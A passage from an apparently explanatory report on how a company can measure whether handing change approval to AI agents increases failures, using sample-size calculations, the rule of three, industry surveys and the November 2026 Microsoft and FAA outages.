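More failures don't always mean more harm. If failures rise from 10 to 24 a week, but each one results in 100 lost orders instead of 300 because canary releases now catch faults sooner, the weekly loss falls from 3,000 orders to 2,400.

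The rate also depends on what the team counts as one change. If agents split what used to be 200 changes into 600 small pull requests containing the same 10 faults, the rate drops from 5% to 1.7%, but customers notice no difference.

The growth in code changes at Spotify led the company to review its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, Spotify's head of technology, gives the company's own view that the pace of change, rather than "AI slop", has tested quality there. Gergely, who writes a newsletter for engineers, says in *Quitting Spotify Podcasts over reliability* that he stopped publishing video podcasts on Spotify because he concluded that reliability "takes a back seat" across much of the company.

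Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* reports that the company, which sells monitoring software, raised its engineers' throughput to 2.5 times its previous level without lowering its standards for quality. But if the same share of changes still fails, customers see 2.5 times as many failures.

### How many changes a comparison needs

Small differences in the failure rate take a long time to detect. If the old rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, the number of changes the shop needs in each period is roughly

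7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual standards for such tests, which are a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001, or roughly 8,000 changes in each period.

The shop would need about 41 weeks of records from before the handover, at 200 changes a week, and another 14 weeks from after it, at 600 a week. By then, the agent's maker may well have replaced the model.

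A less patient manager might compare 600 changes from before with 600 from after. If the rate had risen from 5% to 6%, this would detect it only about one time in eight, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very little evidence that the rate had not risen.

Large differences take far fewer changes to detect. About 430 in each period are enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 5% to 10%. The number of failures can also be more informative than the rate. If the shop normally has 10 failures a week, a week with 24 is very unlikely to be chance, even though the failure rate that week is lower than before.

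Even a clear difference doesn't prove that the handover caused it. The yearly sale may fall in only one of the periods, or the shop may have improved its tests in the meantime. A company with many teams can choose half of them at random to hand over first and have the rest follow six months later, so that both halves go through the same sale and the same model updates. Chen and Stratton's study also relied on differences in timing, but its firms chose their own dates.

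### Disasters too rare to count

None of this works for an event that a company hopes will never happen, such as the permanent loss of the orders table. If an agent has approved 1,000 migrations and none has lost data, the company still can't conclude that the risk is close to zero.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its chance per attempt is about 3 ÷ n. The reasoning takes three steps:

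1. If each migration has a chance p of losing data, the chance that n in a row are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a lucky run would have only a 5% chance.
3. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 1,000 safe migrations, the upper bound on the risk of a loss is therefore about 0.3% per migration. If the shop runs 2,600 migrations a year, that bound would allow nearly 8 losses. The true number is probably much lower, but the clean record can't rule out 8.

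The shop would need 78,000 safe migrations, or 30 years' worth, to show with the same confidence that it would lose data less than once in ten years. The record would also have to come from similar migrations and the same agent. An administrator with 1,000 safe migrations has the same upper bound, so her clean record doesn't prove she is safer than the agent.

A better approach is to split the disaster into steps that the shop can test separately. Here is an example with invented numbers:

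1. The shop counts how many migrations would have destroyed data if they had run as first submitted. It finds 26 in a year, or 1%.
2. It sends the agent 60 destructive migrations as a test, and the agent stops them all. By the rule of three, the agent misses at most 5% of them, so about 1.3 a year would reach the database.
3. It restores a backup every night for a year, and every restore works. A restore therefore fails at most 0.8% of the time, which leaves about 0.01 permanent losses a year, or one in roughly ninety years.

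The shop has learned more from 425 tests than it could have from decades of ordinary work. But the ninety-year figure isn't fit to quote to a board of directors, because the calculation is valid only if the agent and the backups fail independently, and one event can cause both to fail. At DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the database also deleted its snapshots. A migration that silently blanks a few thousand flat numbers might go unnoticed until the last good backup has expired.

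The tests also cover only the kinds of destruction that someone thought to include. The first step has the same weakness, since the shop can't count dangerous migrations that nobody recognized. Reports of near misses help because each one may reveal a danger that wasn't on the list, so managers should welcome an increase in reports after a handover, at least until they know why it happened.

### What the field data show

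In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026). *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals, found that adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. The report describes AI as an amplifier that makes strong organizations stronger and magnifies the problems of weak ones.

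TechTarget quotes DORA's Nathen Harvey, who wasn't surprised that speed improved first. He said there is always pressure to move faster, and stability "kind of comes second".

Two years of similar results are a reason for caution, but they have the same limits as DORA's work on outside approval boards and can't show that AI made releases less stable. The 7.2% comes from people's answers about their own teams, so it doesn't mean that 7.2% more changes failed. Above all, the surveys cover AI in software development in general, while a company planning a handover wants to know about agents that approve changes. DORA doesn't seem to have published an annual survey for 2026 yet.

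*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of the 300 senior engineering leaders in the Undo survey had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They worked at large American and British companies with complex, critical software, and answered in July and August 2026. They estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and 79% said releases were no faster than before AI.

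Undo sells debugging tools, although InfoQ notes that an outside research firm, Coleman Parkes, ran the survey for it. The bigger problem is that the 81% figure doesn't measure how often AI-assisted changes fail. Suppose a large company releases 600 AI-assisted changes a week, and one in 10,000 causes an incident. Over six months, it releases 15,600 such changes and has a 79% chance of at least one incident. The 81% figure is therefore compatible with both extremely reliable code and code that fails every day. If Undo had asked about incidents linked to human-written code, the answer might well have been close to 100%.

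The figures on how respondents' teams spend their week may be more useful, though they are still managers' estimates of other people's time. According to these managers, engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

A few companies have measured changes directly:

- Faros AI found that incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher in teams with high AI adoption, or about 3.4 times the earlier level. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites this figure, which comes from the same data on 22,000 developers that Osmani used.
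- CodeRabbit found 10.83 issues in the average AI-generated pull request and 6.45 in the average human one, in a sample of 470 that Woodruff also cites. An "issue" can be anything from a security hole to a badly chosen name.
- CircleCI, which runs automated tests and releases for other companies, analyzed more than 28 million workflows. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that average throughput rose 59% in a year, mostly thanks to the top 5% of teams, and that AI-generated code broke more often and took longer to fix. A failed workflow often means that a test stopped a bad change, so this is partly a count of near misses.

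Faros comes closest to measuring harm to customers, and its result is the worst of the three. If teams also opened more pull requests, their total number of incidents rose even more. But all three companies sell products to teams that worry about such numbers, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in many ways. By contrast, the Claude Code team reported that the share of merged changes it had to reverse was falling. That team also has an interest in the result, and it knows its tools unusually well.

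No published study seems to compare incidents in teams that handed over an approval to AI agents with incidents in similar teams that kept theirs. A company with twenty teams could produce better evidence than anything now available by having the teams hand over the approval in random order.

### The outages of November 2026

Two large failures occurred on consecutive days in mid-November 2026. The evidence so far suggests that they came from kinds of faults that long predate AI, though many people suspected AI or an attack.

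On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service and many of its other office services failed for customers around the world. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, going by the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). According to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), the cause was a defect in a July update to the servers that connect customers to Microsoft's services. The defect could freeze a server under heavy load and was worse on machines with more processor cores. The load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines.

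The defect had no noticeable effect for more than three months. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions then combined to trigger it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the meeting service Teams moved onto the same servers, and North America reached its busiest hours. The servers would normally have coped with this combination. As each server froze, its traffic moved to the next, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft couldn't quickly undo the July update in the usual ways because it was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update.

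On the afternoon of 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for nearly five hours. A flood of data on its communications network had disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 main control centers. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the agency's account. The excess traffic came from two sites, and the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of them. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The transportation secretary blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, 2026), but the FAA said it was still looking for the root cause and had found no sign of an attack.

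Woodruff cites both outages in an argument about AI, though he concedes that nobody has traced either to AI-written code. He writes that people had designed, reviewed and tested these systems "the old way". If careful people let such faults through, he argues, it is reckless to add code faster than anyone can read it.

This probably goes further than the evidence. Neither organization has said who reviewed the change that caused its outage. Microsoft did state on 13 November that the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026). But in the same statement Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade, and it later gave a different explanation. It also didn't say whether an agent had helped write the July update, which would not be unusual at Microsoft in 2026.

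Serious failures happened before coding agents existed, including the accidents at Knight Capital and GitLab. In 2009, a router that the FAA's contractor Harris (now part of L3Harris) had installed during planned maintenance stopped pilots' flight plans from getting through, and its backup didn't take over for unknown reasons, according to eWEEK's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*. So an agent that lets a serious fault through may still be no worse than the people it replaced.

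Microsoft's outage also shows why the follow-up period matters. A team that checked each change for three months would have recorded the July update as a success.

### Comparing the agent with real people

A company should compare an agent with its current approvers at the workload they would actually face. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer misses 40% of harmful changes when she has 45 minutes for each change and 70% when she has 15. An agent that misses 55% is worse than she was when the company released 200 changes a week, but better than she would be at 600.

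To test whether the new arrangement is safer, the shop can send the same 50 changes with known faults to the agent and to its human reviewers, mixed in with their normal work, and compare which faults each one misses as well as how many. Old records can't answer the question because they come from the quieter period. Public data won't help much because they conflict on how many of agents' pull requests get a real review.

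Before the handover, the shop should write down what result would make it take approval back from the agent, such as a permanent loss of data or more than 15 failures a week for three weeks running. Otherwise, people will be tempted to explain away each bad week, and their explanations may be good ones. The shop also has to keep someone who can do the approvals. If its only database administrator left in the second month, nobody would be there to take over after a bad result in the sixth.
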